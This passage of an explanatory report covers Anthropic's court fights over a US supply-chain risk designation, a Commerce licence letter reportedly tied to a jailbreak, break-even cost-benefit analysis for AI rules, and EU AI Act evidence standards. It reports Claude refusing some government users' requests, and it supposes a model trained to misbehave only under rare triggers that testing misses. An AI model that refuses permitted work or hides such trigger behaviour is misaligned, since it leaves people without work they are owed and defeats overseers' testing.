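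The government's other conduct also cast doubt on its claim that Anthropic was a danger. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security days before he declared it a danger. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. In April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, and the National Security Agency started using it, according to news reports. Lin relied on *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court rejected the official explanation for a new census question because it did not match the record of how officials had made the decision.

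The order vacated the designation and barred the government from enforcing it. It did not require the department to buy anything from Anthropic. The government won on fewer points, including Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### How much deference the department was owed

The government argued that predicting supply-chain risk lay within its special expertise, so the court's review had to be "most deferential". The wording follows *Baltimore Gas*, the nuclear waste case. Lin answered that the designation failed even under maximum deference, because nobody had given an articulable basis for suspecting covert sabotage. On the constitutional claims, she cited the Supreme Court's warning that national security concerns do not justify judges abdicating their role.

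The comparison with *Baltimore Gas* favours her, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had analysed how its assumption could fail. Michael's memorandum contains a conclusion but no analysis of how a vendor would tamper with Claude or whether the department's tests would detect it. The department also could not point to a history of similar conduct, as the government did in *TikTok*.

The government submitted no evidence that its testing was inadequate. A defender of the department could reply that section 3252 concerns the risk of sabotage, and that a competent saboteur leaves no evidence beforehand. If judges wait for signs of a plot, the power may be useless against the threats Congress feared most. Tests might also miss a model trained to misbehave only in rare circumstances, because testers try the prompts they think of. But the government did not make that case, and the same doubt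 about testing would apply to every other developer's models.

### The D.C. Circuit's different answer

In March Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the FASCSA designation while the case proceeded, and on 8 April three judges refused. They weighed the harm a wrong interim decision would do to each side. They saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to Anthropic, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes them. Suspending the designation, in their view, would have judges managing how the Pentagon obtained vital AI technology during an active military conflict. But they agreed to hear the case quickly.

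Under that reasoning, no one has to decide whether the risk claim is true. Courts considering an interim order in wartime will tend to give the government's interests great weight, so a weak assessment can stay in force for months. Judge Lin had struck the balance the other way on 26 March, temporarily blocking the section 3252 designation and the wider bans. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche nevertheless called the April ruling "a resounding victory for military readiness" in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* (2026).

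At the argument on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao asked whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both remarks would apply to any large language model. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called the department's conduct "spectacular overreach", though Whitford (2026) reports in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'* that both sides faced scrutiny.

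On 25 September 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one, with Katsas writing for himself and Rao. The decision depended on FASCSA's wording, which covers the risk that "any person", rather than an adversary, may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. As the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, the judges considered what a supplier does to a product's function and thought its motive irrelevant.

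Under that reading, the department needed only a reasonable worry that Claude would decline a task at a critical moment, and no longer had to show that Anthropic might become a saboteur. The majority found "ample support" for that worry, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Claude had refused government users' requests before, and Anthropic had disputed whether its terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Katsas wrote that since the company was willing and able to enforce its terms through training, the department could fear that a defence system might "fail to engage".

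According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had by then given up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after delivery. The California court treated that retreat as evidence of pretext. The D.C. Circuit thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates. The courts also drew different conclusions from the other facts they shared.

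| Point in dispute | Judge Lin, on section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, on FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct the statute covers | Covert sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation of a product by anyone, whatever the motive |
| Claude's past refusals | A problem with the commercial version, which Anthropic worked to fix | Evidence that built-in limits can stop Claude from doing a task |
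| Anthropic's question about an operation | A remark that led to no action | A reason to doubt that Claude would perform |
| Less intrusive measures | The department never discussed any | The department showed that none were available |
| Missed procedural steps | Serious errors | Harmless errors |
| Why the department acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

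The last four rows are harder to explain by the wording of the statutes. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the Act in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Lin began from the department's duty to produce the analysis Congress had asked for. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit accepted that the department had skipped mandatory procedures before excluding Anthropic, but held that this had made no difference.

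The risk of refusal is better supported than the risk of sabotage because Claude had refused requests, but the evidence is still modest. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial version, and Judge Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved the problem. Refusals are also easier to find than hidden sabotage, because a tester can give the model the task and see whether it complies. The department already tested each new version of Claude this way before using it, though no test covers every situation that could arise in combat.

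Henderson wrote in dissent that Congress had passed FASCSA to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. She objected that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a national security threat. Her concern also applies to other AI developers, because they commonly train models to refuse some requests, which could count as manipulating their own products under the majority's definition. The Act still requires findings that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure would work, but the court accepted brief findings on both in this case.

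### Where the litigation stands

Both rulings remain in effect. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported on 28 August that the government was likely to appeal the California ruling. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*, published after the September ruling, reported no further action in California since the permanent injunction. The government's earlier appeal of Judge Lin's temporary March order had been on hold in the Ninth Circuit while the parties waited for the D.C. Circuit.

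The government therefore needed to win only one of the two cases to keep Claude out of the department's supply chain. Anthropic's California victory still limits the exclusion, since it covers the order to civilian agencies and the ban imposed on military contractors. Government lawyers had already retreated from that ban in court. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* lists their assurances, including that military contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the department.

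### A licence requirement without a record

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the voluntary evaluation of AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department issued a letter requiring a licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's models. The letter did not state a factual basis, and officials gave an explanation only later. Reports linked the letter to a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic objected. Commerce lifted the requirement in part and then in full.

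No court reviewed the letter. Because export controls are exempt from arbitrary-or-capricious review, Anthropic would have had to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Once Commerce withdrew the requirement, a judge would also have had little left to decide.

A jailbreak is evidence of a weakness in a model's safeguards. To judge whether that weakness is dangerous enough to justify a licence, an official needs to know whether the technique works reliably, how much it helps an attacker compared with what other models offer, and whether the developer could fix the flaw. In California, a judge's examination of a written justification led the government to concede that Claude was no riskier than its competitors. Commerce never had to say whether the same was true of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

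Officials can have good reasons for saying little, since the details of a jailbreak could help attackers, and writing a full analysis before acting may take too long if a danger is urgent. An agency can still keep a record that only judges or congressional committees can read. Section 3252 allows the Secretary of War to limit disclosure when he designates a supplier, although in Anthropic's case the government filed the whole administrative record on the public docket.

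Voluntary evaluations under the June order could supply some of the missing evidence if developers agree to them and evaluators record their findings. They would also help outsiders interpret decisions such as lifting the licence requirement. Commerce may have lifted it because Anthropic had dealt with the problem, or because officials decided the danger had been small all along. These explanations have very different implications for the next model with a similar flaw.

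## How can a rule be justified when the probability of harm is unknown?

A US agency can justify a rule against a harm of unknown probability, usually through break-even analysis. The agency works out how likely the harm would have to be for the rule's benefits to equal its costs, then argues that the harm is at least that likely. The Commerce Department did not need such an argument for its letter about Anthropic's models, because the executive order that calls for cost-benefit analysis covers only rules of general application.

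### What the White House asks for

Presidents, not Congress, created most of the cost-benefit requirements. Under President Clinton's *Executive Order 12866* (1993), an agency may adopt a rule only after a reasoned determination that its benefits "justify" its costs. President Reagan's 1981 order was stricter, requiring benefits to outweigh costs (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, 2026). Clinton's wording lets agencies consider effects that nobody can price, which the order calls "difficult to quantify, but nevertheless essential to consider".

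Agencies send significant draft rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) in the White House budget office (OMB). A rule counts as significant if it may affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year, or if it raises novel legal or policy issues. Almost any AI safety rule would raise novel issues, so even a cheap one would probably go to OIRA. If the agency's analysis is poor, OMB may return the rule.

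Executive Order 12866, issued in 1993, exempts foreign affairs rules from White House review, but not rules on exports of "non-defense articles". Commerce can therefore restrict commercial chips without asking for public comment and still have to give the White House a cost estimate.

President Trump's *Executive Order 14192* (2025) adds a requirement that agencies identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one. It also required the total cost of new rules in fiscal year 2025, counting savings from repeals, to be "significantly less than zero". Rules issued for national security, homeland security or foreign affairs are exempt. A second order extended OIRA review to independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which earlier presidents had left out. OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) explains how these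 agencies should comply. According to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service report, the legal status of this extension is uncertain.

### Guidance for unknown probabilities

OMB's detailed instructions are in Circular A-4. The Biden administration revised it in 2023, and the new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. OMB rescinded the revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version.

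For anyone regulating a distant risk, the main loss in the return from the 2023 version of Circular A-4 to the 2003 version was a lower discount rate, the yearly percentage by which analysts shrink future costs and benefits. The 2023 version used 2%, while the 2003 version uses 3% and 7%. A $50 billion harm twenty years away is worth about $34 billion today at 2% and about $13 billion at 7%. A rule that costs money now to prevent that harm must therefore reduce the harm's probability by 2.6 times as much to break even at 7% as at 2%.

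The 2003 circular gives agencies several ways to handle uncertain estimates. For a rule with effects above $1 billion a year, the agency should assign probabilities to the uncertain inputs and report the spread of results, much as Murray and colleagues did for ransomware. For smaller rules, it can use a sensitivity analysis, which changes one assumption at a time to see whether the conclusion changes.

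The ransomware model's baseline loss of $102 million a year assumes 10 criminal crews, within a range of 1 to 40. With one crew the loss is about $10 million, and with 40 it is about $410 million. Suppose a rule would cut these losses by a fifth at a cost of $50 million a year. It would save about $20 million with 10 crews, less than its cost, but about $82 million with 40 crews, more than its cost. Because the result depends on the number of crews, an agency should find out more about how many there are.

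When the science can't support any probabilities, the agency may present separate scenarios without saying how likely each one is, along with any information that helps readers judge their likelihood. It can also run a break-even analysis, which OMB calls a threshold analysis. It should describe in words the effects it could not measure and explain which matter most.

OMB presents break-even analysis as one aid to a decision. Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, would let it settle most cases in which an agency can't quantify everything. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) presents the alternative view that combining priced and unpriced effects is basically a value judgement for the president and his appointees.

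### A break-even example

The figures in this example are an illustration and do not describe any actual rule. An agency proposes security requirements for AI developers that would cost $500 million a year. The requirements are meant to prevent a catastrophe that would cost $50 billion. In any year, the expected benefit is the harm multiplied by the probability that the rule removes:

required reduction in yearly probability = cost of the rule ÷ size of the harm = $0.5 billion ÷ $50 billion = 1 percentage point

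No rule can remove more probability than exists. If this one removes a fifth of the risk, the risk without it must be at least five times as large:

required baseline probability = 1 percentage point ÷ 0.2 = 5% a year

The agency must now persuade people that the catastrophe has at least a 5% chance of happening each year. The table shows how this minimum changes with the other two inputs.

| Size of the harm | Rule removes 5% of the risk | Rule removes 20% | Rule removes 50% |
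|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | Impossible (200%) | 50% | 20% |
| $50 billion | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| $500 billion | 2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

The baseline probability needed to justify the rule falls to a tenth if either the size of the harm or the rule's effect increases tenfold. In practice, the conclusion depends most on the input that people know least about. An agency could bound the size of the harm by studying past disasters. Experts' probabilities for AI catastrophes differ severalfold. There is often no evidence of the rule's effect, because nobody has tried the rule yet. An agency that analyzes only the danger and assumes that the rule removes a fifth of it has not justified its least supported number.

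Legal definitions of catastrophe don't help much here. If a catastrophe caused only the $1 billion in harm that SB 53 sets as its minimum, the rule would have to lower the yearly probability of catastrophe by 50 percentage points to be justified, which is hardly credible. The agency would have to argue that the typical catastrophe is far worse than the legal minimum.

Cheap rules are much easier to justify on this test. If a duty to publish a safety framework cost the industry $10 million a year, it would need to reduce the annual chance of the same $50 billion harm by only 0.02 percentage points. The agency would still have to explain how publishing the framework would reduce that chance.

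### How homeland security uses the method

The Department of Homeland Security has long faced the same problem with terrorism. In 2007 it proposed national security standards for driving licences under the REAL ID Act and estimated that they would cost about $23 billion over ten years. It could not estimate how many attacks the standards would prevent, so it asked how much they would have to lower the chance of an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001 to justify the cost.

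The reduction in risk needed to justify the rule depended on how the department counted the losses. If it counted only the immediate losses, about $64 billion, the standards had to lower the yearly probability of an attack by 3.6 percentage points. If it included longer-run losses, the total rose to about $375 billion and the required reduction fell to 0.61 points. A reader who thought such attacks happen about once in fifty years, or 2% a year, would reject the rule using the first figure, because the required reduction is larger than the whole risk. Using the second figure, the same reader would accept the rule only if licences could prevent nearly a third of attacks.

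The Transportation Security Administration did a similar calculation for airport body scanners, estimating how often they would have to stop an attack to justify their cost. Critics can use the method too. John Mueller and Mark Stewart, who study the costs of counterterrorism, calculated in 2011 that the roughly $75 billion a year the United States had added to homeland security spending would be justified only if it stopped 1,667 attacks a year like the failed Times Square car bomb, or more than four a day. Far fewer would be needed if the attacks were on the scale of September 11.

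These examples show that break-even analysis is most useful for exposing implausible claims. It helps less when the required probability is within the range informed people find reasonable, as with driving licences.

### What judges expect

Outsiders usually can't enforce executive orders, so judges review a rule's economic analysis when a statute calls for it or the agency relies on it, normally under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard.

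Agencies particularly fear *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), in which the D.C. Circuit struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule requiring companies to list board candidates nominated by certain large, long-term shareholders. The SEC expected more competitive elections to improve companies' performance. By law, it had to consider the rule's effects on efficiency, competition and capital formation. The court found that the SEC had "inconsistently and opportunistically framed the costs and benefits". The agency had relied heavily on two studies the judges found unpersuasive, discounted studies with contrary findings, and made no estimate of what companies would spend opposing shareholders' candidates.

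The Clean Air Act required the EPA to regulate toxic emissions from power plants if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". The EPA decided that cost was irrelevant to that initial finding. It later estimated the cost at $9.6 billion a year, while the benefits it could price from cutting the toxic pollutants themselves were only $4 million to $6 million. Counting the accompanying reduction in soot raised the benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled against the EPA by five votes to four. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that no regulation is "appropriate" if it does "significantly more harm than good", but added that the EPA did not have to give every advantage and disadvantage a monetary value.

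*Investment Company Institute v. CFTC* (2013) is a useful precedent for AI regulators. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission made more investment funds register and report data, partly to help it spot the next crisis. The agency put no dollar value on this benefit. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule, reasoning that the law does not require agencies to "measure the immeasurable".

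The SEC lost because it handled the available evidence badly, and the EPA lost because it refused to consider cost. The CFTC won after explaining why it could not quantify its rule's main benefit. A regulator collecting incident reports from AI developers could make much the same argument. A rule restricting the release of models would impose larger costs, and judges would probably want a fuller explanation.

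### Could cost-benefit analysis block frontier AI rules?

Some people who favour AI regulation worry that these requirements will defeat it. Companies can estimate compliance costs and lost sales in dollars, while the main benefit is a lower chance of something that has never happened. An official may give more weight to costs stated in dollars than to a benefit described only in words.

Better Markets (2025), a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, describes a long history of the finance industry using cost-benefit analysis to slow and dilute rules, then challenging in court the rules that survive. OMB's October 2025 memorandum on deregulation treats uncertainty unevenly. According to Epstein Becker Green's *OIRA Memo on Agency Deregulation*, agencies may cite the uncertainty of past cost-benefit projections as a reason to repeal a rule. JD Supra's *Speeding Up Deregulation*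 adds that qualitative factors such as private liberty can justify a repeal. If officials applied the same lenient standard to new rules, a speculative benefit could justify regulating AI, but if they apply it only to repeals, disputed risk models would always count against regulation.

Most of the evidence comes from finance, where statutes often require agencies to consider economic effects. Elsewhere, cost-benefit analysis carries less weight. According to the Congressional Research Service (2022), it is not necessarily decisive and cannot override a statute. If Congress ordered an agency to audit AI developers, the agency could not refuse on the grounds that the benefits were hard to price. The ten-for-one order also gives way to other laws, and its national security exemption would cover many frontier AI rules. By mid-June 2026, more than eight months into the fiscal year, OMB had not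 set that year's cost caps, according to Legis1.

*Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis Under the Trump Administration* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) reports that agencies also often fail to follow Circular A-4, as OMB's own reports to Congress document. Many analyses are a few pages of qualitative discussion that the agency wrote after settling on the rule. Such an analysis can't easily block a rule because it gives little information about whether the rule is worthwhile. Agencies withdraw only about 6% of rules during White House review, for reasons that include politics.

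The administration's priorities probably matter more than the method of analysis. Fraas and colleagues say that since January 2025 it has told agencies to repeal rules that no statute requires, regardless of their costs and benefits. An administration can stop AI rules it opposes without an unfavourable analysis, and it can support rules it wants with a favourable account of benefits that nobody can measure.

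The Transportation Department, which regulates self-driving cars, has put some of this flexibility in writing. According to The National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026), the department's rules must include either a cost-benefit analysis or a reasoned determination that the expected impact or the safety need makes that analysis unwarranted. Officials may also adopt a rule whose costs exceed its benefits if they explain why.

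### California's automated-decision rules

In California, a cost estimate did influence an AI rule. State agencies must write an economic assessment for any regulation with an impact above $50 million. In 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency prepared one for draft rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decision-making technology, which is software that helps decide matters such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. The draft would have required companies to tell people about such software and often let them opt out.

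The agency estimated that the package would cost California businesses about $3.5 billion in its first year, including about $835 million for the automated-decision rules. It forecast about 98,000 fewer jobs at first. It also expected savings from reduced cybercrime, mainly due to the security requirements, to grow from $1.5 billion in 2027 to $66 billion in 2036. The agency put no dollar value on fairer decisions about jobs and loans.

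Business groups said the agency had understated costs, for example by leaving out companies based outside the state, and that its estimate of savings from reduced cybercrime was speculative. Some legislators thought the agency was exceeding its powers, and Governor Newsom urged it in April 2025 to avoid unintended costs. Privacy and labour groups wanted to keep the broader rules.

In May 2025 the agency narrowed its draft automated-decision rules. The first draft had covered software that substantially helped a person to decide. The revision covered only software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and it dropped provisions on behavioural advertising and on the use of personal data to train such systems. The agency's first-year cost estimate fell to about $1.2 billion for the whole package and $143 million for the automated-decision rules. Its board adopted the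 package in July 2025. The package took effect in January 2026, and companies have another year to comply with the automated-decision rules.

The estimate fell because the agency regulated less, not because it had learned more about the cost of each duty. If each unfair decision the rules prevent saved somebody $10,000, an invented figure, the first version would have broken even by preventing 83,500 unfair decisions in its first year, and the revised version would need to prevent 14,300. But the revised rules also reach fewer decisions. If most unfair decisions involve a manager who glances at a score and approves it, the agency may have removed more benefit than cost. Nobody can tell without an estimate of how often each kind of software treats people unfairly. Researchers could measure this, so its absence from the California analysis is more surprising than the same gap in a model of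 AI catastrophe.

### Objections when the harm is a catastrophe

The simplest objection to break-even reasoning is that it leaves the main question unanswered. If an agency shows that a rule is worthwhile when the yearly risk without it is at least 5%, somebody must still decide whether the risk is that high. Defenders reply that this is easier than producing an estimate. Despite their disagreement, people who put the risk at 8%, 15% and 30% should all accept the rule, and those who put it at 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% should all reject it. The method fails only when the estimates fall on both sides of 5%, and even then officials learn which disagreement matters.

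A second problem is that almost any rule would break even when the harm is extreme. Federal agencies value each death they prevent at roughly $13 million. Applied to the whole US population, that gives about $4.4 quadrillion, many times the country's total wealth. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, or roughly 0.005% a year. A rule costing $500 million a year would then break even by removing only about a quarter of one per cent of that risk. Even a useless rule would pass if its supporters claimed it had a tiny effect.

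The $13 million price is part of the problem. Agencies derive it from what people pay to avoid small risks to themselves, and it was never designed for the loss of a whole society. A better defence is to compare alternatives instead of testing each rule against doing nothing. In the first example, suppose the baseline risk is exactly 5%. The $500 million rule removes a fifth of the risk and saves an expected $500 million. A simpler rule costs $50 million, removes a sixth of the risk and saves about $417 million. The expensive rule breaks even, but its extra $450 million buys only about $83 million of additional protection. Executive Order 12866 calls for this comparison because agencies must choose the approach with the largest net benefits.

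Agencies can also use the same catastrophe to justify too many rules. If the yearly risk is 3% and five agencies each claim that their rule removes one percentage point of it, at least two of the claims are false. Homeland security rules are prone to this because many of them cite the same kind of attack. OIRA reviews rules from across the government and could ask the agencies to divide the risk among themselves, but the agencies would have to agree on its size.

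Others object that break-even analysis asks too much of a rule. The calculation treats a certain loss of $500 million as equal to a 1% chance of losing $50 billion, but people buy insurance because they would rather take the certain loss. If the public would pay twice the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe, the required baseline in the example falls from 5% to 2.5%. An agency can openly include such a premium. Its size is a policy choice, and critics could dispute the specific number.

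Finally, the cost of an AI rule may be as uncertain as its benefit. A licensing rule might delay a medical discovery or push development abroad, and companies' compliance budgets include neither. Under the 2003 circular, an agency can ask how large these unpriced costs would have to be to cancel the benefits. If the agency expects the $500 million rule to save $800 million a year, unmeasured losses above $300 million a year would make its costs exceed its benefits. Opponents would then have to explain why they expect losses that large, using forecasts about AI that are no better tested than the agency's.

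## What do European Union and United Kingdom law require?

EU law lets authorities restrict a product before scientists have proved it dangerous, provided the risk is more than hypothetical. This rule, called the precautionary principle, is like break-even analysis in that it addresses harms whose probability nobody knows, but it doesn't require anyone to calculate how likely the harm would have to be to justify the restriction. The United Kingdom has no equivalent rule for AI. British judges ask whether a reasonable official could have relied on the evidence, and Parliament has not yet passed a law on the most capable models.

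### How much uncertainty EU judges accept

The leading case on precaution concerned animal feed. In 1998 the Council, where ministers from the member states meet, banned four antibiotics used to make farm animals grow faster. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to people. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, recounts that the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had seen no immediate risk to public health in Denmark from one of the four, virginiamycin. The committee wanted measurements of how much resistance passed from livestock to people before anyone did a full risk assessment. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued over the ban.

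In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's lower court upheld the Council's ban on the antibiotic virginiamycin as an additive in animal feed. The Council did not need conclusive proof that the risk was real, but it could not act on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk" based on conjecture. It first had to obtain from independent experts as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed. Politicians were then responsible for deciding how much risk society should accept. The Council could therefore depart from the scientific committee's advice, but only if it gave reasons of at least the same scientific quality.

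A claim that AI helps criminals break into company networks would probably pass this test, because officials can cite test results and real attacks. A claim that AI will cause human extinction would be less likely to pass, because the published probabilities rest on personal judgement. Most of the cases concern health and the environment, and it is unclear how far the principle extends to other harms. The AI Act also covers harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.

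Authorities need new evidence to withdraw permission. Also in 2002, the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) annulled Commission decisions that had taken several anti-obesity drugs off the market. It held that a change in medical opinion about how well the drugs worked was not enough without new data. Where safety was in doubt, the authority did not have to resolve the scientific question, but it needed solid evidence that reasonably raised the doubt. By that reasoning, a survey showing that experts had become more worried about AI would be weaker support for withdrawing a model than a new test result.

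### More room for lawmakers than for the Commission

In 2009 the European Parliament and the Council limited MMT, a manganese additive that raises the octane level of petrol, to 6 milligrams of manganese per litre from 2011 and 2 milligrams from 2014. The Commission's impact assessment had not proposed any limit, and a parliamentary committee had wanted a ban. No public body had assessed what MMT does to human health. Studies by carmakers and by MMT producers had reached very different conclusions.

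In *Afton Chemical Limited v Secretary of State for Transport* (2010), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld limits on the fuel additive MMT. It held that the impact assessment did not bind the legislature, which had to show only that it had considered the relevant factors, including studies that appeared after the assessment. Afton, which produced MMT, objected that no science supported the particular figures. The court replied that when the harm is uncertain, the information needed to set a more precise limit is not available.

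That reply would help the EU defend its compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which also isn't based on a measurement of danger. But the MMT limits were provisional. The law required the Commission to develop a test method and report by the end of 2012, and lawmakers could then revise the limits based on the results. The costs were also small because fuel with metallic additives made up less than 0.1% of EU sales. An AI company could argue that its threshold affects a much larger business and has no comparable deadline for better evidence.

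The Commission has less freedom when it applies a law to particular products. In 2013 it restricted three neonicotinoid insecticides after the European Food Safety Authority found high acute risks to honeybees and many gaps in the data. Bayer challenged the restrictions on two of them. In *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the Commission could reopen an approval at any time and rely on any new scientific knowledge, whatever its source. It also held that the food safety authority did not have to follow official testing guidance in which it had found weaknesses.

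Bayer also complained that the assessment was rushed. The lower court had accepted that a later deadline might have let the authority rule out some risks that did not exist, but the Commission had to weigh completeness against speed. That reasoning is useful to an AI regulator, because methods for testing AI models change so quickly that a regulator who waited for settled guidance might never act. The comparison is limited, though, because the pesticide law requires producers to demonstrate safety before sale, while the AI Act does not require approval before a general-purpose model goes on sale.

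The Commission lost a parallel case about fipronil, another insecticide. It had breached the precautionary principle by not comparing the consequences of acting with those of doing nothing, according to a press release from the General Court of the European Union, *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018). A Commission official who wanted to restrict an AI model would therefore have to consider what the model's users would lose.

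Courts can also use the precautionary principle to overturn a regulator's lenient decisions. Leonelli's *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* treats the principle as a built-in limit on EU institutions' discretion. In 2007, for example, EU judges annulled the approval of the weedkiller paraquat after Sweden argued that the Commission had not established its safety. A member state could similarly sue if it thought the Commission had exempted an AI model too easily.

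### What counts as a manifest error

EU judges review an authority's technical assessment for a "manifest error", a misuse of powers or a clear excess of discretion, and do not replace it with their own. *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005) shows that this review can still be demanding. Tetra Laval, which dominated the market for drinks cartons, had bought Sidel, a maker of machines for plastic bottles. The Commission prohibited the merger because it predicted the company would use its strength in cartons to take over the market for bottling machines.

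The Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the evidence is "factually accurate, reliable and consistent", whether it includes everything relevant, and whether it can support the conclusion. It required particularly good evidence in this case because the Commission's prediction of future behaviour depended on chains of cause and effect that were "dimly discernible, uncertain and difficult to establish". The Commission's forecast of how quickly plastic would replace cartons was poorly supported, and the Commission lost the case.

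Most AI risk models also predict behaviour several steps ahead. But merger law sets a higher standard of proof than the precautionary principle. In *Commission v CK Telecoms* (2023), the Court of Justice confirmed that the Commission must show that a merger is more likely than not to harm competition. A 5% chance of harm would not meet that standard, but it could justify a precautionary measure if the harm were serious enough.

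In *Bilbaína de Alquitranes*, a scientific model failed manifest-error review. The Commission had classified coal tar pitch as toxic to aquatic life by adding up the toxicity of its constituents. This assumed that all of them would dissolve in water, but only a tiny fraction did. The General Court annulled the classification, and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in 2017. An AI regulator would risk the same result if it added up an AI model's scores on separate hacking tests without asking whether a real attacker could use all those skills together.

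### The evidence the AI Act requires

The AI Act rests mainly on the same treaty power as the petrol rules in *Afton*. Under that power, the Commission must aim for a high level of protection and take account of new scientific facts. For the largest models, though, the Act shifts part of the burden to the company.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the model counts as having systemic risk. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. With the notification, the company may submit a substantiated argument that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the model remains classified as having systemic risk.

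The definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, so the company's best evidence would probably be low scores on recognised tests. Suppose a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations did far worse than the leading models at hacking, biology and long autonomous tasks. The company's argument would be strong, and stronger still as the leading models improved. If the tests were inconclusive, perhaps because evaluators disagreed about how to score cheating, the company would probably fail to rebut the presumption.

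The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but it has to justify the decision using criteria such as the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy and number of users. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of experts who must be independent of AI providers. The panel may send an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must state the relevant facts and the panel's reasons, but the Commission doesn't have to act on it.

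Under *Pfizer*, if the Commission rejected a full opinion from the panel, it would probably have to justify doing so at the same scientific level as the opinion. Judges might expect a less rigorous justification for rejecting an alert, which reports a suspicion rather than a finding.

The table shows how the evidence varies with the decision.

| Commission decision | Evidence required |
|---|---|
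| Classify a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | The compute figure, unless the company rebuts the presumption |
| Designate a model below the threshold | Capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models |
| Change the compute threshold | Technical developments, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, that make a change necessary |
| Add a use to the high-risk list | A risk at least as great as that of uses already listed |
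| Remove a use from the high-risk list | No remaining significant risk, and no reduction in overall protection |
| Require a company to reduce a systemic risk | A "serious and substantiated concern" after an evaluation |

The high-risk list covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and the main duties for those systems have not yet taken effect. The Commission can draw on past harm and documented allegations to national authorities when it adds a use, so it does not need a forecast. It can change the compute threshold using evidence about technology, without evidence of harm. Parliament or the Council can block either change within three months, or six if they extend the period.

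Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model itself, including by examining source code. It can then require the company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. The phrase "serious and substantiated concern" applies only to the demand to reduce a risk. The provision on withdrawing a model sets no evidential standard, although withdrawal is the harsher measure. EU judges would probably apply the principle of proportionality, which requires the least onerous measure that works. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

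### How a company could challenge a decision

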